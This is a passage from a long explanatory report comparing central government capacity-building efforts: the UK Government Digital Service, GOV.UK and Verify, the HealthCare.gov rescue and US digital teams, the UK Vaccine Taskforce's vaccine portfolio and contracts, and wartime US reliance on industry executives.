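In *Directgov 2010 and Beyond*, Lane Fox (2010) proposed a single government website, for which a central team would commission content from departments. She also wanted a new chief executive in the Cabinet Office with "absolute authority over the user experience" of all government online services and the power to direct all government spending on them. To show why change was needed, she cited the student loan application, which still ended with a 30-page document for the student to print and sign. She estimated that moving 30 per cent of the public's dealings with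 government online would save more than £1.3 billion a year.

Maude accepted most of this quickly. In *Francis Maude's reply to Martha Lane Fox's letter* (2010), he told her that he was "minded to accept your proposals in full" after consulting colleagues, and that officials were already recruiting an executive director. But GDS never got the power to direct all online spending, only a narrower power to review what departments wanted to buy and object.

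### A minister, a team and a veto

GDS had three ways to influence departments, and the first was Maude. Maude (2010) told Parliament that he and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, had written to departments that September to say that services should be online by default. A department that disliked GDS's demands therefore faced two ministers already committed to the policy.

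The second was a staff of designers, programmers and writers who could build things themselves. Chris Chant, the civil servant who first ran the new organisation, told Tom Loosemore, one of Lane Fox's helpers, to "get the people you need", according to the Government Digital Service's *A GDS Story 2010*. Mike Bracken, who had run digital development at the *Guardian* newspaper, took over in July 2011.

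Spending controls, the rules that make departments get approval from a central unit before buying technology, were the third. They began in May 2010 as a freeze on new technology spending above £1 million, and the government made them permanent in March 2011, the month it established GDS. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017) sets out the thresholds that applied by March 2017:

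- Departments needed approval at any price for a website, a mobile app, a public online transaction or a project that checked the public's identity.
- Other digital spending needed approval above £100,000.
- Most other technology, such as internal administrative systems, needed it above £5 million.

The Minister for the Cabinet Office made the final decision on technology spending above £5 million. Because the minister backed GDS, a department could not appeal against GDS to someone neutral, so the minister's support and the spending controls reinforced each other.

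### Building GOV.UK

The new website, GOV.UK, began with four people in an office near Waterloo station in London. The main steps described here come from the Government Digital Service's own timelines, *A GDS Story 2011* and *A GDS Story 2012*, and from the National Audit Office.

| Date | Step | People and cost |
|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | The first members of the prototype team meet | 4 people |
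| 11 May 2011 | The prototype goes online, one day late | About 12 people; £261,000 |
| 29 July 2011 | GDS launches a public petitions service | Built in eight weeks |
| 31 January 2012 | A trial version of GOV.UK opens beside Directgov | Not recorded |
| 17 October 2012 | GOV.UK replaces Directgov and Business Link, the site for companies | 140 people in 14 teams |
| December 2014 | The last departments and agencies finish moving to GOV.UK | 493 staff in GDS as a whole by the end of the financial year |

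The team used agile development, which means building a product in short cycles and changing the plan as users try it. Government usually specified a whole system in advance and signed a long contract for it. *Agile does work in government* (Government Digital Service, 2011) describes how the team spent two weeks recruiting and agreeing what to build. It used records of what people searched for to work out what they wanted from government, and wrote each need on a card. At first it tried to do too much, so it cut the list to the 100 most important needs. Then it worked in weekly cycles, with a short daily meeting and a weekly demonstration.

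Critics of the prototype included Leisa Reichelt, a specialist in designing for users who later joined the Government Digital Service (GDS). She complained that the team talked a lot about users but had not hired anyone to lead design for them. The team also had trouble with its growth of 300 per cent between April and June 2012. In *What we've learnt about scaling agile* (2012), GDS admitted that it should have taken on less work, because explaining the work to so many newcomers slowed everyone down.

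The exact cost of the finished site is unknown. The £261,000 covered only the prototype, and GDS did not divide its staff costs between programmes until 2016–17. Its entire budget for 2012–13, the year of the launch, was £36.9 million. For comparison, Lane Fox estimated that the government spent a total of around £560 million a year on websites before it began closing them.

GDS's first usable result, the petitions service, came about four months after the government first mentioned the new organisation in public. GOV.UK took another fifteen months. GDS had absorbed Directgov's staff, most of whom had to reapply for jobs. Sarah Richards, who led the writers on both sites, later said that GDS could not have published GOV.UK in that time without Directgov.

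In Content Design London's *GOV.UK beta*, Richards recalls that departments unwilling to cooperate kept saying "you can't do this" and predicting that the site would never launch. She thinks they became more cooperative because they knew her team was ready to go around them. Departments also did not have enough people to prepare their pages, so GDS recruited and trained editors and sent them in, according to Content Design London's *GOV.UK*.

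### What the controls saved

GDS reported that spending controls saved £1.3 billion in the five years to April 2016. Ministers sometimes quoted larger totals, such as the £1.7 billion they claimed digital and technology work had saved in 2014–15 alone, compared with 2009–10. UKAuthority's *Audit shows £1.7 billion in reduced costs for 2014-15 against 2009-10* attributes only £391 million of that to GDS's controls, cancelled projects and related measures.

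Even the smaller claims are uncertain. GDS calculated savings from the forecasts in departments' business cases, so nobody could confirm them until the projects ended. The government's internal auditors therefore gave only "moderate assurance" for the 2015–16 figures. In 2013 the National Audit Office had judged that 41 per cent of the savings were likely to recur every year. Others, such as those from cancelling a project, may occur only once. The auditors accepted, however, that the controls had helped departments make substantial cuts.

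A team of eight reviewed about 500 requests a year, and spent most of its time on small ones:

| Size of request | Share of the team's time | Share of savings in 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Under £1 million | 47% | 1% |
| £1 million to £5 million | 23% | 2% |
| £5 million to £50 million | 26% | 29% |
| £50 million or more | 4% | 67% |

Nearly half of GDS's workload consisted of small requests that offered little chance to save money, but many of these were for public websites and online forms, where GDS wanted departments to follow its design standards. From April 2014 its staff also assessed new services against these standards before letting them onto GOV.UK as finished products. By the end of 2016 they had carried out 283 assessments, and departments had passed 66 per cent of them. The National Audit Office credits these standards and controls with making services more consistent.

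Departments complained to the auditors that the standards were so broad that they could not predict how GDS would apply them. Guidance was hard to find and sometimes out of date; advice on one technical subject was spread over two official manuals and at least eleven blog posts. Approvals could take a long time once a project had also been through the Treasury and the department's own committees. GDS complained that projects came to it too late to change easily. In 2016–17, 40 per cent of those that reached it with a full business case had never come to it before.

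In 2017 the Government Digital Service (GDS) began reviewing each department's plans for the next 18 months instead of waiting for individual requests. The Department for Work and Pensions, which ran the government's largest set of computer systems, praised the new approach in *How GDS is saving money and thousands of hours* (2018). The post appeared on GDS's own blog, so the praise is weak evidence, but it suggests that departments objected less to central review than to how GDS had done it.

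Refusing contracts did little to change who supplied the government. GDS restricted contracts above £100 million and set up an online catalogue to help smaller firms sell to departments. In 2015–16 large companies still received 94 per cent of the government's spending on digital and technology suppliers, less than one percentage point below their share three years earlier.

### Changing whole services

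In 2012 the government chose 25 heavily used services, such as voter registration and Carer's Allowance, for GDS and departments to redesign from end to end. By March 2015, 15 were in full use and five more were in public trials. GDS's own review, which had figures for 22 of the services, found that over ten years the benefits would exceed the costs for 12 and fall short for 10. In nearly two thirds of the services, the online improvements had not led departments to change their older systems or make them more efficient.

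GOV.UK had mostly involved publishing information, which GDS could rewrite without touching a department's records. Redesigning a benefit or a tax required an understanding of decades-old computer systems, the law behind them and the staff who used them, which departments had and GDS largely lacked.

GOV.UK Verify, a system for proving one's identity online, exposed the gap. GDS wanted people to do this once and then use the same login everywhere in government:

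1. A person who wanted, say, to claim a tax refund chose a private company, such as Barclays or the Post Office.
2. The company checked the person's passport, driving licence, credit history or other evidence, and issued a login.
3. The department then looked for the same person in its own records.

This arrangement avoided a single government database of identities, which would have worried people concerned about privacy. But many people did not have the right documents, and even a successful applicant could be stuck if the department's records did not match. In 2018, 38 per cent of those who tried to reach the driver licensing agency's services through Verify managed to open an account, and 8.3 per cent of this group then failed the match.

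The results, from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019), were far below GDS's forecasts:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million by February 2019 |
| Government services connected | 46 by March 2018 | 17 by then; 19 by February 2019 |
| Applicants verified at the first attempt | 90% | 48% |
| Benefits, 2016–17 to 2019–20 | £873 million | £217 million, by GDS's revised estimate |

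By September 2018 GDS had spent at least £154 million on Verify and the programme before it, or more than £50 for each user at the time. It paid companies over £20 on average for each new identity they verified to the usual standard. It expected this price to fall as numbers grew, but the price did not fall. GDS meant to recover some of the money by charging departments £1.20 a year for each user, but only the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), paid. Six other bodies owed £2 million between them, and the Cabinet Office had sent one agency's invoices to the wrong address.

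More than 20 reviews examined the programme. In July 2018 the government's own project inspectors recommended closing it as soon as practicable, and that October ministers announced that public funding would end in March 2020. They could not close it immediately because Universal Credit, the main welfare benefit, relied on it. BBC News' *Verify* reports that the government defended the programme by saying such difficulties are normal "at the forefront of new technology". That may excuse a disappointing first version, but it does not explain why GDS never fully analysed how existing services identified their customers before asking those services to switch.

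HMRC had practical reasons for keeping its older login system, the Government Gateway. Verify could not handle businesses, or accountants acting for clients. HMRC also needed to move customers quickly to its new online services, and it thought the early versions of Verify would not help. The Public Accounts Committee's *Government flagship digital identification system failing its users* (2019) largely sided with the departments, concluding that GDS had failed to make a product they wanted and that the Cabinet Office had again tried to impose a central scheme on "unpersuaded departments".

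Many Universal Credit claimants could not prove their identity online through Verify, a problem that giving GDS more power would not have solved. The Department for Work and Pensions had planned for 90 per cent of claimants to use the service, but only 38 per cent could verify their identity online. The department expected to spend about £40 million over ten years checking the rest by hand. GDS did not make Verify compulsory at an early stage, and doing so would have spread this problem to other departments.

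### The HealthCare.gov rescue

The United States faced the same problem publicly when HealthCare.gov failed. The site opened on 1 October 2013 so that people in 36 states could buy insurance under President Obama's health care law. Most visitors could not get through, and officials counted six enrolments on the first day. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency in charge, had split the work among dozens of contractors without making clear who would combine the parts. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the agency had begun the project without effective planning or oversight. The money committed to the main contract had risen from $56 million to more than $209 million.

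In October Obama put Jeffrey Zients, a businessman and former acting budget director, in charge of repairs. Todd Park, the government's chief technology officer, brought in a handful of engineers, including Mikey Dickerson, who was on leave from Google. They found that nobody could see from one place whether the site was working, so they installed monitoring first. They also stored frequently requested data where the site could reach it quickly, which reduced demand on the overloaded database. Dickerson ran meetings twice a day where the person who knew most about a problem spoke, regardless of rank, and nobody was allowed to argue about blame.

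By 1 December officials reported more than 400 fixes. Pages that had taken eight seconds to load now took less than one, and the site could serve 50,000 people at once. By the following April, more than five million people had used the site to choose a plan. The contractors' own engineers still made most of the changes. The newcomers found the worst faults and decided what to fix first, and the contractors listened partly because the team had come from the White House.

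### Two American teams without a veto

Two permanent units followed in 2014. In March the General Services Administration, which handles federal buildings and purchasing, opened 18F. It built software for other agencies and charged them for it. In August the White House budget office set up the United States Digital Service, led by Dickerson. It sent small teams to agencies with troubled projects.

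Both units hired mainly on temporary appointments, typically for two years and extendable to four. This let engineers join without giving up a career in industry, and it let managers avoid much of the usual hiring process. But people left soon after they had learned how an agency's systems worked.

Neither digital team could block an agency's purchases. In December 2014 Congress gave agencies' own chief information officers more say over technology budgets, so that power stayed inside each agency. The two teams had to rely on invitations and persuasion, though the Digital Service could also use its position in the White House.

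In 2016 the GAO surveyed agencies that had used 18F and the Digital Service. Of 26 project managers who had worked with 18F, 23 were satisfied, as were all nine who answered about the Digital Service. These answers did not show whether services had improved, and the GAO found that neither unit had properly measured its results. The Digital Service had set performance measures for only one of its goals. The GAO also criticised the budget office for failing to explain how new digital teams inside agencies should work with the chief information officers. 18F, which charged agencies for its work, had also lost more than $30 million by mid-2016, according to its parent agency's inspector general.

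### Did money matter more than talent?

The difference in reach between GDS and the US Digital Service is the best evidence that authority over money mattered more than talent. GDS moved every department to one website in under four years and could examine almost any public online service before a department paid for it. The US Digital Service worked on 13 projects in 11 agencies in its first year. Both countries had recruited able people from technology companies, so talent alone is unlikely to explain the difference. GDS's savings are further evidence, since two thirds of those it claimed for 2015–16 came from very large contracts that it could refuse.

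The comparison is an imperfect test, however, because Britain's government is smaller and more centralised, and GDS had a determined minister for its first four years. Congress also funds American agencies separately and protects their independence, so a White House unit with GDS's powers would have met much stronger opposition.

The controls also required talented staff to work. Eight reviewers without technical knowledge could have rejected expensive requests, but they could not have told a department how to build the same thing more cheaply. GOV.UK gave GDS's objections some credibility, because departments could see that GDS staff had built a large website. HealthCare.gov recovered in two months under a team with no general control over spending, although the President badly needed the site to work.

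Verify is the clearest example of the limits of GDS's power. Every project that checked the public's identity came under the spending controls, regardless of cost, so GDS had more formal power over these projects than over almost any other technology. It could reject a department's alternative to Verify, but it could not make Verify work for a claimant who had no passport or for an accountant filing on a client's behalf.

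## How the Vaccine Taskforce bought vaccines before anyone knew they worked

Unlike the Government Digital Service, which could refuse to let a department buy something, the Vaccine Taskforce had to persuade drug companies to sell to it, while every rich country wanted the same products and nobody knew whether any of them would work. Public Health England and the health service already ran 17 routine vaccination programmes, but according to the National Audit Office they ordered vaccines only after the regulator had approved them. That approach could not secure early supplies of a Covid-19 vaccine, because in early 2020 there was none to approve.

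### Why the health department did not keep the job

Until March 2020 the Department of Health and Social Care led the government's work on vaccines. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought the department had too many other urgent problems to give vaccines enough attention. He had run research at the drug company GSK, and he argued that the task included getting a vaccine from the laboratory through clinical trials and into mass production, as well as buying and distributing it. On 24 March he told Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's chief adviser, that vaccines "can't all just sit in" the health department. The next day the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, agreed that the business department should lead, since it already had links with life sciences companies.

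Alexandra Jones, the business department's director of science, set up the first version of the Taskforce. *Witness Statement of Alexandra Jones* (2025) shows that her team grew quickly but soon needed more senior leaders and in-house experts. An industry survey in early March had found that Britain could not manufacture mRNA vaccines, one of the most promising new types.

In *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham*, Bingham (2024) is harsher about the civil service. She thought the health department had planned too narrowly around influenza and that officials were generally suspicious of industry. When she took charge in May, she found that they had hired a management consultancy with no specialist knowledge of vaccines to survey the world's vaccine candidates. She gave the job to her own experts. Bingham was criticising a system she had come in to change, but Jones, who led the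 original team, also says it needed more expertise.

### A chair from industry and an official in charge of the money

At first the Taskforce had two boards, one of officials chaired by Jones and one of outside experts chaired by Vallance. Bingham sat on the expert board, which met by video call every two weeks. On 25 April she warned Vallance that universities with promising vaccines were arranging manufacture separately, without enough help from specialists. Some were talking to companies that planned to produce the vaccine abroad, where a government might block exports until it had met its own country's needs. Vallance agreed that the Taskforce needed a stronger central team with a budget.

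Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, chose Bingham as chair on 5 May, without an open competition. She agreed to serve unpaid for six months if she could report directly to him, work within the business department and get fast decisions, have a dedicated budget, and approve the Taskforce's public statements. Johnson told her he hoped the first successful vaccine would have a British flag on it. She replied that her task was to find one that worked, wherever it came from.

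The Cabinet Secretary recruited Nick Elliott, who had a military background and worked on defence purchasing, as the Taskforce's director general. Bingham set the strategy and chose the industry experts. Elliott built the team of officials, made sure the Taskforce followed the law and government procedure, and answered to the business department's accounting officer for its performance. The deputy chair, Clive Dix, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that they had a steering group by 25 May. Dix, who had run biotechnology companies, led the scientists who compared vaccines. Madelaine McTernan, who came from a government-owned company that handles complex commercial deals, led the contract negotiations.

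The arrangement relied on Bingham and Elliott working well together, because only the Prime Minister was senior to both of them. The government did not agree Elliott's exact responsibilities until November 2020, when the Taskforce had already signed at least four contracts.

By December about 40 per cent of the Taskforce's roughly 200 staff came from outside the civil service. The Taskforce expected to spend £91 million on running costs up to 2022–23, or about 1.5 per cent of its £6.1 billion budget.

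### From 190 candidates to seven deals

The Taskforce narrowed the field in several steps, which the National Audit Office describes:

| Stage | Vaccines left | How the Taskforce chose them |
|---|---|---|
| All known candidates, April 2020 | About 190 | In development anywhere in the world |
| First cut | About 50 | Able to start clinical trials in 2020 |
| Shortlist | 23 | Likely to produce a useful immune response, from a company that could probably deliver |
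| First detailed checks | 12 | Given priority among the 23 |
| Deals by 8 December 2020 | 7 | Five signed contracts and two outline deals |

The first cut removed almost three quarters of the candidates on speed alone, because the department wanted a vaccine within 12 to 18 months. A slower one might have turned out better. For the 12 candidates it examined first, Dix's team studied results from laboratory tests and early trials, and the companies' plans for large-scale production.

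Ministers approved purchases one at a time as information arrived, and officials said this prevented them from comparing all the candidates side by side. Buying this way was reasonable in a hurry, but without common scores, outsiders cannot easily check whether the Taskforce rejected a better vaccine than one it bought.

Bingham and Dix wanted at least one vaccine of each main type. Whole-virus vaccines contain an inactivated virus, while protein vaccines contain only a piece of one. A viral-vector vaccine uses a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions into the body's cells, which then make a piece of the coronavirus for the immune system to recognise. An mRNA vaccine delivers similar instructions without a virus. Whole-virus and protein vaccines had a long record but took longer to develop. An mRNA vaccine was quick to design, but in May 2020 no regulator had approved one for any disease.

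The seven deals covered all four types:

| Developer | Type | Doses (million) | Position on 8 December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford and AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 100 | Contract signed in August |
| Valneva | Whole virus | 60 | Contract signed in September |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | 40 | Contract signed in October |
| Novavax | Protein | 60 | Contract signed in October |
| Moderna | mRNA | 7 | Contract signed in November |
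| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | 90 together with Janssen | Outline deal |
| Janssen | Viral vector | 90 together with Sanofi and GSK | Outline deal |

Britain could have bought vaccines jointly with the European Union, but it would have had no say in the choice of vaccines and would have had to abandon its talks with AstraZeneca. It did join COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, and paid £71 million for access to nine candidates. It bought very few doses this way because its own purchases succeeded, according to the UK government.

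### The portfolio arithmetic

In its business case, the Taskforce estimated that any one vaccine had a 5 per cent chance of proving safe and effective in a pessimistic scenario and a 10 per cent chance in an optimistic one. Vaccine experts had told Bingham in April that a candidate already in clinical trials had about a 15 per cent chance and that the others had 10 per cent or less.

Suppose that each vaccine succeeds or fails independently. If each has probability *p* of success, the chance that all *n* vaccines fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 12 vaccines at 10 per cent each, the chance that all fail is 0.9¹², or 28 per cent, which leaves a 72 per cent chance of at least one success. Other cases work in the same way:

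| Number of vaccines | 5% chance each | 10% chance each | 15% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 56% |
| 7 | 30% | 52% | 68% |
| 12 | 46% | 72% | 86% |
| 14 | 51% | 77% | 90% |

The department originally planned to buy 12 vaccines, with an option on two more. In June 2020 it estimated a 26 to 77 per cent chance of getting a successful vaccine into use on schedule. The upper figure matches the chance that at least one of 14 vaccines would work if each had an independent 10 per cent chance. This may be a coincidence, since the department's estimate also covered delivery.

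The weakness in this calculation is that it assumes each vaccine's chance of success was independent of the others'. Nobody had developed a successful vaccine against a human coronavirus. The Taskforce's advisers also worried that antibodies might make the disease worse, as they can with dengue, and the virus might mutate too quickly for any vaccine to keep up. Any of these problems could have caused every candidate to fail.

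Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that no vaccine can work against the virus. For each vaccine to have a 10 per cent chance overall, it must have a 20 per cent chance if a working vaccine is possible. The chance that at least one of 12 works is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹²), or 47 per cent, compared with 72 per cent if the vaccines succeeded or failed independently. Buying more vaccines could not raise the chance above 50 per cent.

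Vaccines of the same type can also share a fault. If they always succeeded or failed together, the seven deals would amount to only four separate bets. With a 10 per cent chance of success for each bet, the chance of at least one success would fall from 52 to 34 per cent. The true figure was probably between the two, because vaccines of one type can still differ in dose, ingredients and manufacture. Bingham and Dix therefore had good reason to prefer a new type to another vaccine of a type they already had.

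Regulators had authorised three of the seven vaccines by early January 2021. If each vaccine had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of three or more succeeding would be less than 3 per cent. Either the estimates were too low or the vaccines benefited from a common factor, such as the virus being easier to vaccinate against than the experts feared.

### Getting a deal through Whitehall

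The government's advisers wanted to vaccinate about 30 million people first, mostly with two doses each. This made Britain a small customer compared with the United States, Japan or the European Union. The Taskforce tried to make up for this by helping companies run clinical trials and find factories, and by paying early. Small companies usually wanted more of this help than large ones.

A typical purchase went through these steps:

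1. Dix's team recommended a vaccine, and the steering group decided whether to pursue it.
2. The Taskforce agreed outline terms with the company, which bound neither side.
3. McTernan negotiated the contract while Elliott prepared the business case.
4. The department's investment committee and its accounting officer reviewed the proposal.
5. For anything above £150 million, a panel of four ministers made the final decision.

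The ministers came from the business department, the health department, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, so one meeting could settle what might otherwise have taken several. By 8 December the panel had met six times and approved every vaccine contract. A separate panel of senior officials handled smaller investments. The Taskforce's higher spending limits and faster committee reviews also saved time.

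Bingham thought this process worked well, but she disliked the standard business case, which often ran to more than 100 pages and had no section on the science. She also complained that the Treasury did not endorse the Taskforce's overall budget until September, three months after the first estimate. She said the delay did no harm, because the Taskforce could negotiate without final approval.

Bingham's sharpest complaint was about the National Audit Office, which decided in July 2020 to investigate the Taskforce. She objected that its requests would distract her team at a critical time, and the auditors postponed the start by a month. She later wrote that the investigation was "poorly conceived in its outline and inadequate in its execution". She was probably right that it took up valuable time, but it also allowed the auditors to tell Parliament how much public money was at risk within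 eight months of the Taskforce's creation.

### What the contracts committed the government to

Sources give different dates for the same purchase because some count outline deals and others count contracts. The outline deal with AstraZeneca dates from May 2020 and the contract from August. Bingham recalls that the Taskforce had signed no contracts in July. An outline deal showed that both sides wanted to agree, but it did not oblige the company to deliver. Only 267 million of the 357 million doses that the government counted in December were under contract.

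Those 267 million doses were due to cost £2.9 billion, an average of about £580 million for each vaccine, compared with the £294 million the department had estimated in June. The department had agreed to pay £914 million upfront, before it knew whether the regulator would approve any of the five vaccines. If the regulator approved a vaccine, the upfront payment would count towards the price of the doses. If the vaccine failed, the department would get back all the money under one contract, some of it under two and none under the other two.

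Each contract also contained an indemnity, a promise that the government would cover the company's costs if people sued over harmful side effects. Four of the five set no limit on what the government might have to pay.

These risks were worth taking only if an early vaccine was valuable enough. The department put the economic benefit of its programme at between £11 billion and £231 billion, without counting most of the benefits to health. A £5.2 billion budget would have been worthwhile if the chance of success was above about 47 per cent at the lowest estimate, or just over 2 per cent at the highest. The real thresholds were lower, since the government would owe much of the money only if vaccines worked. Bingham considered the benefit figures speculative, but even the lowest was a reasonable argument for taking the risk.

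### Factories that came too late or backed the wrong vaccine

By December 2020 the department had also committed £302 million to manufacturing in Britain. Some of this was useful early. The Taskforce reserved a production line in Wrexham, which put the AstraZeneca vaccine into vials, and paid for equipment at a plant in Oxfordshire that made most of Britain's supply of it. Other projects never produced a Covid-19 vaccine during the pandemic:

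- **Braintree.** The department approved £127 million to buy and convert a factory that had been built for animal vaccines. In February 2021 the Taskforce told it to make a vaccine from the German company CureVac, which then gave disappointing trial results.
- **The Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre.** Public funding for this new site in Oxfordshire rose from £65 million in 2018 to about £205 million. It was still unfinished and over budget in October 2021. The centre could not make mRNA vaccines, which doctors by then preferred, and the American company Catalent bought it the following April.
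- **Darlington.** The Taskforce planned to use an existing technology centre for a vaccine from Imperial College London, then for CureVac's. It needed neither.

Buying several vaccines at once was likely to leave some factories idle, and the Taskforce could not know in 2020 which ones. This is a good defence of Braintree and Darlington, but a weaker one of the Oxfordshire centre, which also ran late and over budget. By February 2022, 62 per cent of Britain's supply had come entirely from abroad, so the new factories mattered mainly as insurance against export bans.

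### The people who would give the injections

The Taskforce was also slow to involve the organisations that would deliver the vaccine. After the Taskforce reorganised in June 2020, Public Health England complained that the Taskforce's senior boards did not always include anyone with experience of running vaccination programmes. By August, Public Health England, the health service and the health department had each set up a separate board to plan the rollout. Public Health England and the health service did not get regular senior seats on the programme board until September.

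In May, Cabinet Office officials invited Bingham's team to meetings about the rollout. She thought these were a distraction, because the Taskforce had not yet chosen any vaccines. But its choices determined what the health service would have to do. The Pfizer vaccine had to be stored between −80°C and −60°C. It came in packs of 975 doses, which lasted only five days in a refrigerator after thawing. This made it much harder to take to a care home than an ordinary flu vaccine.

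The late start on planning was risky, but it caused no obvious delay. The health service gave its first injection on 8 December, six days after the regulator approved the vaccine.

### Outsiders, money, science or luck?

Britain started vaccinating before any other European country and gave about 132 million doses in 2021. Hallett cites an estimate that the vaccines saved almost 450,000 lives in England and more than 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023. Britain would eventually have bought vaccines without the Taskforce, so the Taskforce can take credit only for the lives saved by earlier or larger supplies. Nobody has a reliable figure for those.

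Earlier research was essential. Scientists at Oxford and elsewhere had spent years developing the viral-vector and mRNA methods, and Hallett lists decades of global research first among the reasons for success. But other rich countries could buy the same vaccines, so research alone does not explain why Britain was early.

Britain was ahead of its neighbours mostly because its regulator approved the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, while the European regulator approved it on 21 December. European Union countries had also ordered the vaccine, and most began using it within a week of the European approval.

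Ample funding helped the Taskforce order a wide range of vaccines before the trial results came in. It paid £914 million upfront, about £14 per person in Britain, while the European Commission's €2.7 billion programme came to about €6 per person. The two sums cover somewhat different costs, but they suggest that Britain was willing to risk more per person. Hallett recommends keeping this approach for the next pandemic.

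The best evidence for the value of outsiders comes from comparing the vaccine programme with the one for drugs to treat Covid-19. The government gave the drugs programme to a separate taskforce in the health department, although the Vaccine Taskforce kept some work on antibody treatments, including preventive ones. A closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) called the drugs programme slower, more bureaucratic and more limited than the vaccine programme. The comparison supports Bingham's case for industry experts but does not prove it, because the submission was an advocate's argument and the two tasks were different. British researchers also found one of the pandemic's most important treatments, the cheap steroid dexamethasone, in a trial that began before either taskforce was fully running.

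Luck also played a part in the Taskforce's creation. The chief scientific adviser is not responsible for developing vaccines, and the government's science department told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that Vallance became involved largely because of his background in medicine and industry. Jones could not say whether the Taskforce would have existed under an adviser from another field. Without the Taskforce, effective vaccines would still have appeared, but Britain would probably have had fewer to choose from and waited longer for doses.

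Starmer (2026), responding to the inquiry as Prime Minister, also credited the health services that could reach the whole population. This is fair, since a purchasing unit could not have vaccinated anyone by itself.

The United States ran a similar programme, Operation Warp Speed, which it announced on 15 May 2020, the day before Britain confirmed Bingham's appointment. The American government also paired an industry scientist, Moncef Slaoui, with a general, Gustave Perna. It supported all of the seven developers Britain backed except Valneva, and began vaccinating on 14 December. Darius Hughes of Moderna told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the two programmes were very similar. He also confirmed that all the trials of Moderna's first Covid-19 vaccine took place in the United States with Warp Speed's help, so Britain bought a vaccine that another government had helped to test. The success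 of both programmes is encouraging for the method they shared, but they were not separate tests of it, because both depended largely on the same vaccines.

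## When the state borrows experts from the industry it oversees

The Vaccine Taskforce's scientists knew the drug companies well because they had spent much of their careers working for them. Governments often have to rely on such people because few people understand the technology in a new or secret field, and most of them work for the firms that the government must buy from or regulate. Without their help, officials cannot judge the firms' claims. But experts from industry may favour old colleagues or a company they expect to return to.

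A government can depend on an industry for four things:

- Staff, when companies employ nearly everyone with the right experience.
- Data, when only the companies hold the figures or test results that officials need. AI institutes, for example, rely on AI companies for access to models.
- Facilities, when only the companies can supply the factories, pipelines or laboratories.
- The definition of the problem, when officials adopt the industry's view of which risks matter and which solutions are realistic.

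Dependence on the industry's definition of the problem is the hardest kind to notice, because everyone involved may be honest. Scholars call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the usual result, because an industry has more at stake in its own regulation than any citizen does and tries harder to shape it.

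### Executives on a dollar a year

During the First World War the American government brought in business executives whose companies kept paying them. Federal law generally barred agencies from accepting free labour, so the government paid each a token dollar a year. The government also needed the companies' data. Silsbee, an official at the agency that controlled wartime fuel, found that nobody in Washington had adequate statistics on oil. He turned to a committee of oil companies, and about 500 of their employees prepared detailed reports for him, which he had no comparable government figures to check against.

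The "dollar-a-year men" returned in the Second World War. On 16 January 1942 President Roosevelt created the War Production Board to direct industry's war work, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. Its chairman, Donald Nelson, had been an executive at the retailer Sears, Roebuck. He had to decide at once whether to keep these company-paid men, because a Senate committee led by Harry Truman had just criticised their use.

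Truman's committee was hard to dismiss as partisan. Roosevelt had pressed him to fill it with New Deal supporters, but Truman chose members from both parties, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*. The committee had also caught the Army wasting money. The Senate Historical Office reports that the Army laid 17 miles of railway to help build a camp, although it could not finish the line in time and all the materials came by truck. The Army changed how it awarded contracts after the committee's report.

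The committee objected that men on company payrolls were influencing decisions such as how far to expand production and how much profit to allow on war contracts. It did not have to prove corruption to make this criticism. An executive might sincerely believe that the country had enough aluminium plants, but his company would also face fewer competitors after the war if nobody built more.

Nelson kept all the dollar-a-year men. Glotzer (1942), a Trotskyist writer who mocked the decision, reports Nelson's reasoning that such qualified people would not give up their private incomes for government salaries of about $10,000 a year. A senior oil executive could indeed earn more than five times as much. But Nelson's argument explains only why he needed company money to recruit these men, not why they should help decide questions that affected their own industries.

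Glotzer also records newspapers complaining that the committee had not named anyone. Soon afterwards, Truman (1942), in *National defense. Investigation of national defense program*, reported on a more specific case, Robert Guthrie's charges about how dollar-a-year men were running the board's programme to convert civilian industries to war production. A manufacturer that converted early could lose customers to rivals that kept making consumer goods, so a company and the government could easily disagree about converting.

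The committee does not seem to have objected to industry experience itself. *Discussion of Truman Committee Report*, from April 1942, responds to excerpts that include a proposal for the board to draft a trained production executive from the aircraft industry to lead its aircraft planning. The practice also survived the criticism. *Dollar-a-year and without compensation personnel policies of War Production Board*, McMeer's official study for the board, follows the policy to November 1945.

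### Oil men in charge of oil

The Petroleum Administration for War managed the country's wartime oil supply and drew much of its staff from the oil companies. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes headed it but left the daily work to his deputy, Ralph Davies. According to Time's *New Giant*, Davies had joined Standard Oil of California as a 16-year-old clerk and risen to senior vice president on $57,000 a year. He was in line to become the company's president when he left in 1941.

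The government also needed the companies to build things. Some of the leading companies formed a non-profit, War Emergency Pipelines, to lay the Big Inch, a roughly 1,400-mile pipeline. According to the trade magazine World Oil (2016), the non-profit recruited about 82 contractors and 16,000 workers. They laid the first section in Texas on 3 August 1942, had oil flowing to Illinois by the end of the year and finished in August 1943.

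In November 1945 the board that coordinated the Army's and Navy's fuel supplies said that a lack of petroleum products had not delayed "a single operation", according to Financial History (2020). This is strong evidence that the oil men were competent, but it doesn't help much in judging whether their companies got better terms than they should have, because the armed forces were judging only whether the fuel arrived.

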